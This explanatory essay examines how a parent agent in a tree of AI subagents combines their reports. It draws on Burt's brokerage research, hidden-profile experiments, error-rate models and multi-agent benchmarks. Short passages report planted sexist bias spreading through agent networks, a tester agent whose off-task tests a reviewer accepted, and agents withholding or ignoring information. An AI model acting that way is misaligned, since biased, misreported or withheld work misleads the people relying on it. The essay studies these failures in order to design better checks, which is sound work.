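In the code review, the parent is the only node that has read about both the login flaw and the design. The sociology paper *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) argues that this kind of position should produce good ideas. People in the same group come to think and work alike, so someone with contacts in several groups knows more ways of doing things and has more to choose from and combine, which Burt calls a vision advantage. He describes this as "creativity as an import-export business". The broker doesn't have to be cleverer than anyone else, because an idea that is ordinary in one group can be new and valuable in another.

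### Four levels of brokerage

Burt lists four levels at which a broker can create value. The simplest is to make two groups aware of each other's interests and difficulties. Suppose the style child recommends splitting a long login function into three, and the test child reports that twelve tests call that function by name. A parent that has read both reports can warn the programmer that the split will break those tests.

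A broker can also carry a good practice from one group to another. Suppose the security child found the copies of the login check by searching for the line that reads a login's expiry date. The parent can give that search to a new test child and ask which copies have no tests.

The next level is to draw an analogy between groups that seem irrelevant to each other. Suppose the test child reports that each of the five services keeps its own sample data, and that the five sets have diverged. Sample data has little to do with security, but the parent might infer that five copies of a login check will diverge too, even if somebody repairs the two faulty ones today. Burt thinks this step is hard for people who have spent a long time in one group, because they look for reasons their own situation is different.

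The highest level is synthesis, in which the broker combines elements from both groups into something new. Moving the login check back into one central service is a synthesis because the reason to do it depends on both the flaw and the design.

In three of these examples, the children only have to know different facts. Transferring a practice also requires one child to have found a way of working that its sibling hasn't.

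### 673 managers and their ideas

Burt tested the argument in 2001 on the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of one of America's largest electronics companies. He used a web survey to ask them what one thing they would change to improve supply-chain management and with whom they discussed such matters. The survey produced 455 ideas. Two senior managers, who ran the supply chains of two of the largest business units, rated each idea from 1 to 5 for the value it could generate, without knowing who had proposed it.

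Burt compared the results with each manager's constraint, multiplied by 100, so a low score is supposed to mean contacts who mostly don't talk to each other. Managers with low constraint did better on every measure:

- **Promotion.** Over the following year, 42% of managers got a promotion or an above-average raise. For a manager of typical age, Burt's model predicts 68% at a constraint of 10 and 28% at 100.
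- **Evaluation.** Supervisors rated 16% of managers "outstanding" two years in a row. The model predicts 32% at a constraint of 10.
- **Pay.** Each extra point of constraint went with about $690 less salary for directors and vice presidents and $220 less for senior managers, after allowing for rank, age, role and location. In the lowest ranks there was no reliable difference.
- **Ideas.** The third of managers with the lowest constraint had an average rating of 2.4, and both judges dismissed 14% of their ideas. For the third with the highest constraint, the figures were 1.5 and 43%.

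The result about ideas is the most relevant to a tree, because a parent has to come up with ideas but earns no salary. In Burt's model, halving a manager's constraint goes with a rating about half a point higher for the manager's idea. Once the model includes constraint, a manager's rank, age and education no longer predict the rating. Grades from the company's leadership course, which 114 of the managers had taken, don't predict it either, so ability doesn't seem to explain both the better ideas and the more varied contacts.

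This is only an association, as Burt stresses: "Networks do not act, they are a context for action." People known for good ideas may attract contacts from other groups, and constraint may mostly reflect how many contacts someone has. The study also covers only one firm.

The ratings also have problems. Burt expected the judges to tire, so he listed the 48 ideas from the three highest ranks first. The first 50 ideas averaged 2.7 and the last 50 averaged 1.4, and nobody can tell how much of that drop is due to rank and how much to fatigue. Burt controlled for both, and the ratings were still associated with constraint. The judges may also have favoured ideas that addressed their own worries about coordinating business units. Burt doubts this but says only an experiment could settle it.

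One of the lowest-rated ideas described, in great detail, a set of computer changes that would save buyers from contacting individual managers about budgets. One judge gave it a 1, and the other refused to rate it, explaining that he had skipped ideas that were "too local in nature, incomprehensible, vague, or too whiny". Burt concedes that the idea's value is hard to assess without knowing the project, so it may have been a good one. The ratings therefore partly measure how well an idea reads to someone at the top, and a parent can undervalue a child's report in the same way.

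The company was also much like a tree. Burt counted 514 discussion ties among its 89 most senior supply-chain managers: 321 were within a business unit, 178 involved headquarters, and only 15 directly connected managers in different units. Headquarters was in the parent's position, but Burt regarded its ties as partly a continuation of the bureaucracy. He saw the missing ties between units as the opportunity for an enterprising manager. A manager who regularly talks to another unit is more like a child with a pointer to its sibling than like a parent. Constraint doesn't distinguish such a child from a parent, so some of this evidence in favour of brokers may be evidence for connecting siblings.

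### What became of the ideas

Ten months after the survey, Burt asked the new head of supply-chain operations about 100 of the ideas, including the highest-rated and all those from the upper ranks. As far as the new head knew, only 16 of the managers had tried to gather support for their idea.

Most managers had discussed their ideas with people close to them. In 36% of cases, that person was the contact with the most ties to the manager's other contacts, and in 74% it was one of the top three. The managers who acted on their ideas had spoken to more distant contacts. Burt concluded that good ideas arose where groups met but then spread in a way that kept the groups separate.

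A parent's job is easier in one respect, because it can put its idea straight into its answer without persuading any colleagues. But that answer only goes up the tree. Suppose a parent in the middle of the tree realizes that copied login checks are probably also a problem in the billing software, which belongs to another branch. Nothing in its own question prompts it to mention this. For the idea to reach the billing branch, the root would have to learn of it, see that it is relevant there and send it down.

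### Varied contacts or full reports

Burt's argument covers how varied a broker's contacts are, but not how much each contact tells the broker. In *The Diversity-Bandwidth Trade-off*, Aral and Van Alstyne (2011) argued that people usually have to trade variety against bandwidth, the volume of communication in each tie. People talk more, and more openly, to those who share their friends. Contacts from separate groups have more varied news but pass on less of it.

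They illustrate this with two people, Alex and Beth. Alex has two contacts who don't know each other. Each has news on four topics, with no overlap between them, and tells Alex two items, so he learns four new things. Beth's two contacts are close to each other and have news on the same four topics, but each tells her three items. She learns three new things from one contact and, on average, 0.75 from the other, for a total of 3.75, slightly fewer than Alex.

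Small changes reverse the result. If Alex's contacts tell him one item each and Beth's tell her four, Alex learns two things and Beth learns four. If the volumes are the original ones but each contact has news on 12 topics, Alex still learns four things while Beth learns 5.25 on average, because her contacts repeat each other less often.

To test the theory, Aral and Van Alstyne analyzed ten months of email at an American executive recruiting firm with 14 offices. They had the content of the messages, so they could measure how much new information each recruiter received without inferring it from the network. When a recruiter's network became one standard deviation more diverse, bandwidth fell by 21%. An increase of one standard deviation in bandwidth was associated with 0.35 standard deviations more new information, compared with 0.07 for the same increase in diversity. Recruiters who received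 one standard deviation more new information brought in about $2,900 more revenue a month, although the benefit shrank as they received more.

The social reasons for this trade-off don't apply to a tree, because a parent doesn't need a friendship with a child to ask it for 500 words. But a parent can read only a limited amount, so it faces a similar choice. If its limit is 3,500 words, for example, it can read seven reports of 500 words or twenty of 175.

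Aral and Van Alstyne found that bandwidth mattered more when contacts knew about many topics and when their information changed quickly, and that diversity mattered less when contacts' information overlapped. If a parent divides its question well, its children's information will overlap little, and once a child finishes its work, its information stops changing. Both conditions favour many children with short reports. But a security child that has read 40 files has information on many topics, and a 175-word report won't cover them. If these findings carry over, a parent should use many children for narrow questions and fewer children, with fuller reports, for broad ones.

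### Siblings that are copies of each other

The main objection to applying Burt's argument to a tree is that the argument requires groups that think differently, whereas siblings are often copies of one person or model. A broker between two identical groups would have nothing to pass from one to the other.

Experiments by Anthropic show how alike copies can be. In one, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no assigned subject, several agents titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group of agents had to create something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other.

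Anthropic explains that agents differ only in their underlying model, the software around it, and their context. These agents had nearly the same context when they made their choices. Siblings in a tree usually have different contexts, because the parent has given them different questions and they have read different material. If a second copy of the model had read the security child's files, it would probably have written much the same report, but the architecture child couldn't have written it because it had never seen those files.

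A parent can therefore gain from its children's different evidence and from their different habits of thought. If the children are copies of each other, the gain from different evidence remains in full, but the gain from different habits of thought mostly disappears, although different material may lead two copies to different methods. Burt's managers had both kinds of variety, and his study can't separate their effects. The recruiters' email weakly suggests that evidence matters more. Recruiters whose contacts had varied project experience received more varied information, but three quarters of this association disappeared once Aral and Van Alstyne accounted for the structure of the network.

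When two copies disagree in their reports, it most likely means that one has read something the other hasn't, so the parent has a good reason to ask what it was. Disagreement between people is harder to interpret because it may also come from different temperaments. This advantage only helps if the parent notices the disagreement, and a parent that is itself a copy may share its children's blind spots.

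Human brokers also differ from parents in how long they have to learn about those they connect. Burt's managers had worked for the company for an average of 18 years and had known the people they discussed their work with for eight. In that time, a broker learns who knows what and how to explain one group's concerns to another. A parent may exist for only a single question. It has a record of what it asked each child, but not of what the child came across while answering.

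A language model's training covers enough security and software design that it doesn't need years to understand both. It will still lack local knowledge, such as which of the five services has a history of faulty changes, unless someone wrote that down. But a new parent isn't used to one group's way of working, so it may be freer to draw the analogies that Burt thinks long-serving insiders resist.

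### Facts that matter only together

Psychologists use the hidden profile, a design that Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985, to test whether a group can use evidence that its members hold separately. The facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option. The right option becomes clear only when members pool the facts that each of them holds alone, and they don't know in advance which facts those are.

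Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adapted this design for AI agents. In one task, four agents must choose between three places of refuge. All four know that West City and East Town are well prepared, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

- The river is just below the bridge to West City.
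- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town.
- A fire has blocked the truck.

The dam's water will probably flood the bridge, and the stranded truck is probably blocking the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. The four agents form six pairs, and the private facts combine into a warning in only two of them. No agent can tell from its own fact which of those two pairs it belongs to. The login flaw and the design verdict are related in the same way.

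Li and colleagues built 65 such tasks, called HiddenBench, and tested 15 models from 2025. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. On three of the tasks, human groups also did worse, scoring 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test with newer models. In each of 400 trials per model, four agents discussed two options and then voted. For most models, the right option won a majority in only 17 to 36% of trials, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 scored about 85%, and a single agent with all the facts scored close to 100%.

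That single agent is like a parent whose children have passed on everything they know. Its score is strong evidence that one reader can integrate scattered facts, at least when there are few of them. But such integration matters less often in practice than in these tasks. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, wrote 57 of the 65 HiddenBench tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that it solved at least 80% of the time with all the facts and at most 20% of the time without them. Many real questions, such as the multiplication in Ought's example, have no hidden profile.

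### Getting the facts to the reader

Li and colleagues changed the discussion in several ways to find out whether the groups failed to share facts or failed to combine them. The table shows the percentage of correct choices on 18 tasks.

| What the agents did | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed freely | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| Discussed, with a secretary summarizing each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
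| Gave one or two facts and an objection, then voted | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Disclosed everything before the discussion | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Full disclosure almost eliminated the failures, so these models could combine the facts once they had them. With a secretary that could repeat only what the agents had already disclosed, GPT-4.1 still got three quarters of the tasks wrong. The secretary is like a parent that summarizes whatever its children choose to report. A parent's ability to combine facts is therefore of little use until the facts reach it.

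Telling agents to share everything they know doesn't guarantee that they will. GPT-4.1 agents given this instruction scored 46.7% on three tasks, compared with 23.3% without it. In the last row of the table, the researchers' program added the facts to each agent's first message, so the agents couldn't leave any out. Writing "report everything relevant" in a subagent's instructions is the weaker of these two methods.

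The third row looks like the most practical for a tree. In each of two rounds, every agent gave one or two relevant facts and one reason the leading option might be wrong. The group then summed up and voted. A parent could ask for the same facts and reason in every report. In the code review, "the design is tidy" would then come with a reason to doubt it, such as "the login check now exists in five places".

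These groups had no parent, and their members discussed and voted as equals. Siblings in a tree can't talk to each other, so they can't rush into agreement as GPT-4.1's groups often did, but they can still all choose the same wrong answer. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 agents chose the right option less than 1% of the time on three tasks, because they all started from the same misleading facts. In this worst case of reporting loss, a parent that asked four of them only for a verdict would receive near-unanimous support for the wrong option and might mistake it for independent confirmation.

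Engineers could try to restore some variety of thought by telling one copy to disagree. Li and colleagues found that a single dissenter raised GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 49.2% in groups of four, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6% on a small set of tasks. Telling one copy to disagree seems to help when a model agrees too readily, but to disrupt a model whose copies were already sharing facts well.

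Discussion helped larger groups less, improving accuracy by 35 percentage points with three agents but by less than one point with seven. However, each group size was tested on different tasks, and most sizes had only a handful. A tree might work better with more children, since each child reports whether or not its siblings do, but the parent then has more to read.

### A controller that asks questions

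A parent can also look for missing facts. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) adds a controller to the HiddenBench discussions. The controller decides who speaks next and what to ask for, but never proposes an answer. After each message, every agent states how likely it thinks each option is. The controller uses these estimates, together with measures of repetition and new evidence, to decide whether to ask an agent to challenge the leading option, explain a disagreement, provide a new fact, or speak up after contributing little. When it requests evidence, it asks the agent that has spoken least, on the assumption that this agent has the most left to share.

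A version of the controller with simple fixed rules did best, averaging 83% across 12 models. Agents that took turns scored 26%, and agents that had all the facts but didn't discuss them scored 70%. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the controller did at least as well as the agents that had all the facts.

The gain over full information was largest for small models. Qwen3-4B got 37% of tasks right with all the facts and 84% with the best controller, while the stronger DeepSeek-v4-Pro went from 95% to 100%. A weak model apparently uses facts better when it receives them a few at a time, with an explanation of why each one matters. A small model acting as the parent might therefore need more than a complete set of facts.

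The comparison may be slightly uneven. The controller's scores are all multiples of 1/45, although HiddenBench has 65 tasks, so Babu and colleagues probably scored it on a subset. The method also takes a lot of computation, because before each real message the system tries every available request, records how all the agents react, and keeps only one of the results.

Babu and colleagues removed one type of request at a time to see how accuracy changed. It fell most without the request to quiet agents, and removing the request for new facts also lowered it a lot. Removing the challenge had a modest effect, and removing the request to explain disagreements had the smallest, so drawing out facts was more useful than prompting an argument. In a further test, each agent in a group used a different model. Strong mixed groups generally benefited most from the controller, while weak ones remained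 poor at extracting evidence.

The controller did only part of a parent's job, because the agents could all read the discussion and chose the answer by voting. A parent would have to ask the questions, read the replies and write the answer itself. It could still apply the most useful rule with just one more question. Before writing the code review, it could ask the child whose report contained the fewest facts what else that child had noticed. If the child had already shut down, the parent would need a saved transcript to do this.

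## Errors the parent catches and errors it adds

Children also make ordinary mistakes. The security child might report that all five services reject expired logins when two accept them. The parent may catch this mistake, but it may also misread a correct report or make an error while writing its own answer. Whether the parent makes the answer more reliable depends on how often it catches errors and how often it adds them.

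### Three error rates

Suppose each of n children makes an error with probability p, the parent catches and fixes each error with probability d, and the parent adds an error of its own with probability e. If a single remaining error spoils the answer, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − e)(1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

The probability that the parent adds no error is 1 − e. The probability that a given child makes an error and the parent misses it is p(1 − d), so the rest of the product is the probability that no error from any of the n children gets through. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) derives the formula without e.

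If five children were each wrong 10% of the time and a program pasted their reports together, 41% of answers would contain an error. A parent that catches 80% of errors cuts this to 10%, or to 14% if it also adds an error 5% of the time. The parent would do more harm than good only if it added an error more than about 35% of the time.

That margin is large because the children are unreliable. If each is wrong only 1% of the time, the pasted reports contain an error 4.9% of the time, and the same parent raises the failure rate to 5.9%. The failure rate cannot fall below e, however good the children are. When one model runs the whole tree, a better model should improve the parent along with the children, but strong children with a weaker parent could fail more often than they would with no parent.

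The comparison slightly undervalues the parent because the model counts only errors, not whatever the parent contributes by combining findings. The model also doesn't account for questions that nobody asked.

The formula assumes that the children err independently, the parent is equally likely to catch any error, and the parent's own errors are unrelated to the children's. If the children's errors tend to occur together, the formula overestimates how many answers they spoil. Five children that always erred together would spoil 10% of unchecked answers instead of 41%. Errors that a child shares with its parent are much more dangerous.

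### When the parent has the same blind spots

Suppose the parent catches 80% of errors outside its blind spots and none inside them. If half of the children's errors fall in those blind spots, d drops to 40%. The table shows the effect with five children that are each wrong 10% of the time.

| Errors the parent catches (d) | Failure if e = 0 | Failure if e = 5% | Parent does net harm if e exceeds |
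|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 14% | 35% |
| 40% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| 29% | 31% | 34% | 15% |
| 0% | 41% | 44% | 0% |

Failure rates rise in deeper trees. Suppose each of the five children is itself a parent with five children, and every parent has the same d and an e of 5%. With d at 80%, the extra level raises the failure rate from 14% to 18%. With d at 40%, it rises from 30% to 65%. While errors are rare, each level multiplies the error rate by roughly n(1 − d), which is 1 in the first case and 3 in the second. A parent with five children therefore has to catch at least 80% of errors to keep them from building up.

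Banu also gives a formula for a checker whose misses are correlated with the worker's errors. If the worker errs with probability p, the checker misses with probability q, and the correlation between the two events is ρ, an error gets through with probability

pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

With p at 10% and q at 20%, the joint probability is 2% if the two are independent and 5.6% if ρ is 0.3. Banu cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected if their failures were independent. Different people wrote those versions, whereas a parent and child in a tree may be copies of one model.

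In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models check their own answers. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each then judged its own answers in a fresh context. On average, they accepted 71% of their wrong answers and rejected the other 29%, which is the figure in the table. For all six, the odds of accepting an error were higher when it was their own than when it came from another model, by a factor of 2.3 to 8.5 after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were.

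Even when the first answer was hidden and the model had to solve the problem again, it made the same or a compatible error 79% of the time. A parent reading text would probably do better, because these models were small and accepted wrong answers much less often when the images weren't medical.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect in a chain of reasoning, both for people and for models. A reader can see a contradiction in the text, but has to think of what should have been there to notice an omission. If the security child says nothing about the other three services, the parent's d for that omission may be close to zero.

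Using a different model for the parent should help, but models from different companies can still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions both got wrong. One pair, from Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to over 99% of these questions, although the companies had disclosed no direct relationship between the two models. More accurate models also made more similar errors. So replacing every model in a tree with a stronger one would reduce p, but the remaining errors might be harder for the parent to catch.

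### Five ways to arrange the agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a central checker with the alternatives in 260 configurations, which combined six benchmarks, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five architectures. The architectures were a single agent; independent agents whose outputs a program joined without comparing them; a centralized system with an orchestrator; a decentralized system in which all agents debated; and a hybrid with an orchestrator and some direct contact between subagents. All five used the same tools and prompts, with matched computing budgets.

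| Architecture | Tasks solved | Overhead | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 |

Overhead is the number of extra turns the agents took compared with a single agent, which averaged 7.2. The centralized system took 27.7 turns and solved about as many tasks.

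Error amplification fell from 17.2 with independent agents to 4.4 with a centralized system. These figures estimate, from the agents' transcripts, how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't count wrong answers, so the drop is weaker evidence for a central checker than it looks. A single agent already failed 53% of the tasks, so no system could fail 17.2 times as often. Independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and the centralized system failed almost exactly as often as a single agent.

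Kim and colleagues also fitted a regression to predict performance, and error amplification was not a significant predictor (p = 0.658). Its interaction with single-agent performance on the task was significant only before they corrected for testing many predictors at once. The regression was a weak test because it used one amplification figure per architecture for all six benchmarks. With only five distinct values, the effect of amplification is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between architectures.

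These figures can't be used to estimate d. In the simple model, cutting amplification from 17.2 to 4.4 would mean that the orchestrator catches about 74% of errors, but Banu warns against this reading. Both figures are also too high for the model, in which errors can't multiply by more than the number of agents, and these systems had at most four.

The centralized system reduced some types of error more than others. Context omissions, where an agent fails to use a fact that it or another agent has already established, fell from 16–25% at baseline to 8.3%. Logical contradictions fell from 12–19% to 9.1%, while accumulated numerical errors fell only from 21–24% to 18.3%. *Critical or Compliant?* found omissions the hardest type to catch, but the orchestrator seems to have been good at catching them, probably because it often has the missing fact from another subagent's report. It would not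 have this advantage if no report contained the fact.

The orchestrator also made new kinds of error possible. Misread messages and confused assignments, which can't happen with a single agent, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in the centralized system and 12.4% in the hybrid. These coordination failures count toward e, as do ordinary slips by the parent. The hybrid's higher rate suggests that links between siblings can also add errors.

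The averages combine very different results across tasks. On a benchmark of financial analysis, the centralized system solved 63.1% of tasks and a single agent solved 34.9%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, a benchmark of planning in the game Minecraft, a single agent solved 56.8% of tasks and independent agents solved 17.0%, a relative loss of 70.0%. The centralized system also did worse than the single agent on PlanCraft, with a relative loss of 50.3%.

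The transcripts suggest why. A financial question split naturally into regulatory news, company filings and operations, which subagents could research in parallel. To make a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The centralized system added two unnecessary handoffs by assigning one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall.

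Adding agents also tended to hurt when a single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks. One possible reason, based on the error model, is that a parent has fewer errors to catch when workers rarely make them but can still add its own.

In a smaller test on web research, strong subagents with a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents with a strong orchestrator in all three model families. Żywot and colleagues had found that subagent size hardly mattered, but their subagents mostly handled simple requests. A poor search on a difficult research question may leave an orchestrator with nothing it can repair.

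### Which failures go with which structure

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, used 851 transcripts of multi-agent runs, labeled for 14 types of failure, to test whether the types depended on how the agents communicated. The association was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 409.9, p = 1.2 × 10⁻⁷⁰). Centralized systems were associated with failed verification, while layered systems, which pass work from one stage to the next, were associated with agents withholding or ignoring information.

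An amplification tree has both structures. If the associations carry over, a shallow tree should fail mostly because parents check badly, and a deep tree should also lose information on the way up.

However, all 165 centralized transcripts came from one software framework, Magentic, and all 256 layered ones from another, ChatDev, so the difference may come from the frameworks' instructions or their typical tasks. The researchers also built 408 transcripts in a single framework and report a broadly similar pattern, but they planted many of the failures in those runs. A system with a designated checker may also give annotators more failed checks to label.

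In one of the transcripts, from a system in which all agents shared a message pool, the agents were building a file-transfer tool, and a reviewer asked for tests of interrupted transfers. The tester instead wrote tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and the reviewer accepted them as correct. They may well have been correct, but they didn't test what the reviewer had asked for. A parent can make the same mistake if it checks whether a child's report is sound but not whether it addresses the assigned subtask.

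### How far the centre should trust itself

A parent whose own view conflicts with its children's reports has to decide how much weight to give each. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, tested this with seven agents that judged whether 448 claims from a fact-checking site were true. In the star arrangement, six outer agents sent their verdicts, confidence and reasons to a central agent, which read them before forming its own verdict. A formula then combined all seven verdicts, multiplying the central agent's confidence by a number α and each outer agent's confidence by 1 − α.

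Even with an α of 0.75, five of the six outer agents can overrule the centre if all seven agents are equally confident, because the centre then has only a third of the total weight. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| α | Centre's share of the weight | Final accuracy | Outer agents' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 69% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 5% | 75% | 71% |
| 0.50 | 14% | 77% | 73% |
| 0.75 | 33% | 82% | 77% |
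| 1 | 100% | 77% | 75% |

Accuracy was highest at 0.75 for all three models in the star, and also in a three-level hierarchy. This suggests that a parent should give its own judgment more weight than any one report but still let the reports together outweigh it.

The last column casts doubt on this conclusion. The outer agents gave their verdicts before the formula combined them and received nothing back, so α shouldn't have affected the agents' accuracy. Yet their accuracy varied about as much as the final accuracy did. Something else may have differed between the runs, so the best value of α remains uncertain.

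Han and colleagues also gave one branch of outer agents the same model as the centre and the other branch a different model. When the weaker GPT-3.5 was at the centre, its final verdict matched 81% of the verdicts from its own copies and 69% of those from GPT-4o, although the GPT-4o agents were right more often. The centre may have favoured reasoning like its own, or the copies may have made the same mistakes as the centre. The stronger outer agents didn't fully make up for the weaker centre, as final accuracy was 77%, compared with 82% when the two models were swapped.

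### How an error spreads from the centre

Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, planted bias at different points in a network and traced its effects. Five copies of a model predicted people's income, whether they would reoffend, or whether they would return to hospital. In the star network, the central agent gave an initial decision, the four outer agents responded to it, and the central agent then made the final decision. The researchers replaced some agents' responses with a "yes" for every man and a "no" for every woman, plus a sexist justification.

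With Qwen3-8B, bias at the centre changed about 27% of the outer agents' decisions and 22% of the centre's own final decisions. Bias in one, two or three outer agents changed almost nothing, but bias in all four changed the centre's decision in about 13.5% of cases. The centre was also the most influential place to plant bias for every other model tested.

A single bad agent did little harm in these results because all five agents had the same facts and the same question, so the centre could ignore a strange answer and rely on the others. But in a code review where only the security child has read the login code, there may be no other report to contradict it if it gets the facts wrong.

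The results about the centre apply better to a parent, because it also speaks first when it writes its questions. If it asks "Can you confirm that the new design is sound?", the children may lean towards yes, and the parent may then treat their agreement as evidence. A neutral question avoids this. Reading the children's reasons more carefully may not help, since some agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender and still changed their decisions in the biased direction.

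*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the effective number of independent opinions reflected in a group's conclusion. If agent i's initial opinion has weight qᵢ in the final result, the effective number is 1/Σqᵢ². For agents that keep averaging their views with their contacts' and pay equal attention to each, this eventually becomes (Σdᵢ)²/Σdᵢ², where dᵢ is the number of contacts agent i has. A star with one centre and 23 outer agents has an effective number of 3.8, and the number stays below 4 however many outer agents join. The outer agents hear only the centre, so its initial opinion ends up with half the total weight.

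A parent that reads 23 independent reports once and weighs them equally would still have 23 independent opinions. That number falls only when the parent shares its own view with the children and they repeat it as theirs, which can happen when the parent asks repeated follow-up questions.

In experiments with up to 24 copies of one model, a confident but wrong agent at the hub misled groups of every size tested when agents attended mainly to the most influential source. Spreading their attention more widely raised accuracy by 64 percentage points on a version of HiddenBench. Reducing the weight of any source that was getting more than its share of attention also prevented most of the damage on that task. That remedy works only when agents have several sources, and a child in a plain tree hears only from its parent.

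### Siblings cannot correct the parent

In a debate or on a shared forum, an agent can object when another agent misstates its finding. In a plain tree, the parent writes its answer after the children have reported, and they never see it. If the security child reported that two services accept expired logins and the parent writes that they reject them, the only worker that would recognize the mistake can't point it out. The node above the parent might catch it, but it has only the parent's version, and if the parent is the root, no node is left to check.

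The parent could send its draft back to the children and ask each one whether the draft misstates its findings. With five children, this takes five short calls. If they catch 80% of the parent's errors, e falls from 5% to 1%, and the failure rate in the original example drops from 14% to just over 10%. The children need access to their evidence, so this works best if the system has saved their transcripts. The experiments on planted bias suggest that here, too, a child may go along with a confident draft. Asking it to compare particular sentences with its evidence is probably safer than asking whether it agrees.

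Having each child check the parent's draft only catches errors about what individual children found. If the parent wrongly concludes that five copies of the login check are harmless, each child may still confirm that the draft reports its own finding correctly.

### Reading the reports twice

A second parent could read the same reports and check the first one's answer. If it catches 80% of the errors that remain, including those the first parent added, the failure rate in the example falls from 14% to 3%. If it misses mostly the same kinds of errors as the first parent and catches only 20%, the rate falls to 11%.

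Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested second reviews on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. If d took these values, five children who are each wrong 10% of the time would produce a failure rate of 26% with the two Opus reviews and 20% with the mixed pair, before counting any errors the reviewers added.

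The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from combining different models, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. A cheaper model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did no better than the original model reviewing in a fresh session. An engineer choosing a second reader should therefore prioritize a model's capability over its difference from the original.

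Extra checking can also add errors. In earlier work by Song, a second round of review in the same session produced 62% more false alarms and found no more real errors. A more targeted check by Jin and colleagues overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers that a model had accepted, but also 12.1% of the right ones. A second reader should probably flag problems instead of rewriting the answer, so that a false alarm wastes some time but doesn't automatically become an error.

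Giving every parent a second reader adds far fewer nodes than duplicating the whole tree. In a tree with a root, five middle nodes and 25 leaves, only six of the 31 nodes are parents, so their second readers add 19% more nodes. A second reader for the root alone adds 3%, and the root is the best place to start because no other node checks its answer. But a second reader that sees only the reports can't recover anything the children left out, and it has the same limits as the parent on how much it can read.

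When two parents disagree, Jin and colleagues' targeted check may work better than asking a third to vote, since two of the three could share an error. They identified the smallest observable difference between two conflicting answers, then had a fresh copy of the model look for it without seeing either answer. In the code review, one parent might call the login flaw a local bug while the other says it comes from the new design. Both explanations could fit the two faulty services, so it is more useful to find out how many services contain their own copy of the login check. A new child can count them in the code without knowing what either parent concluded.
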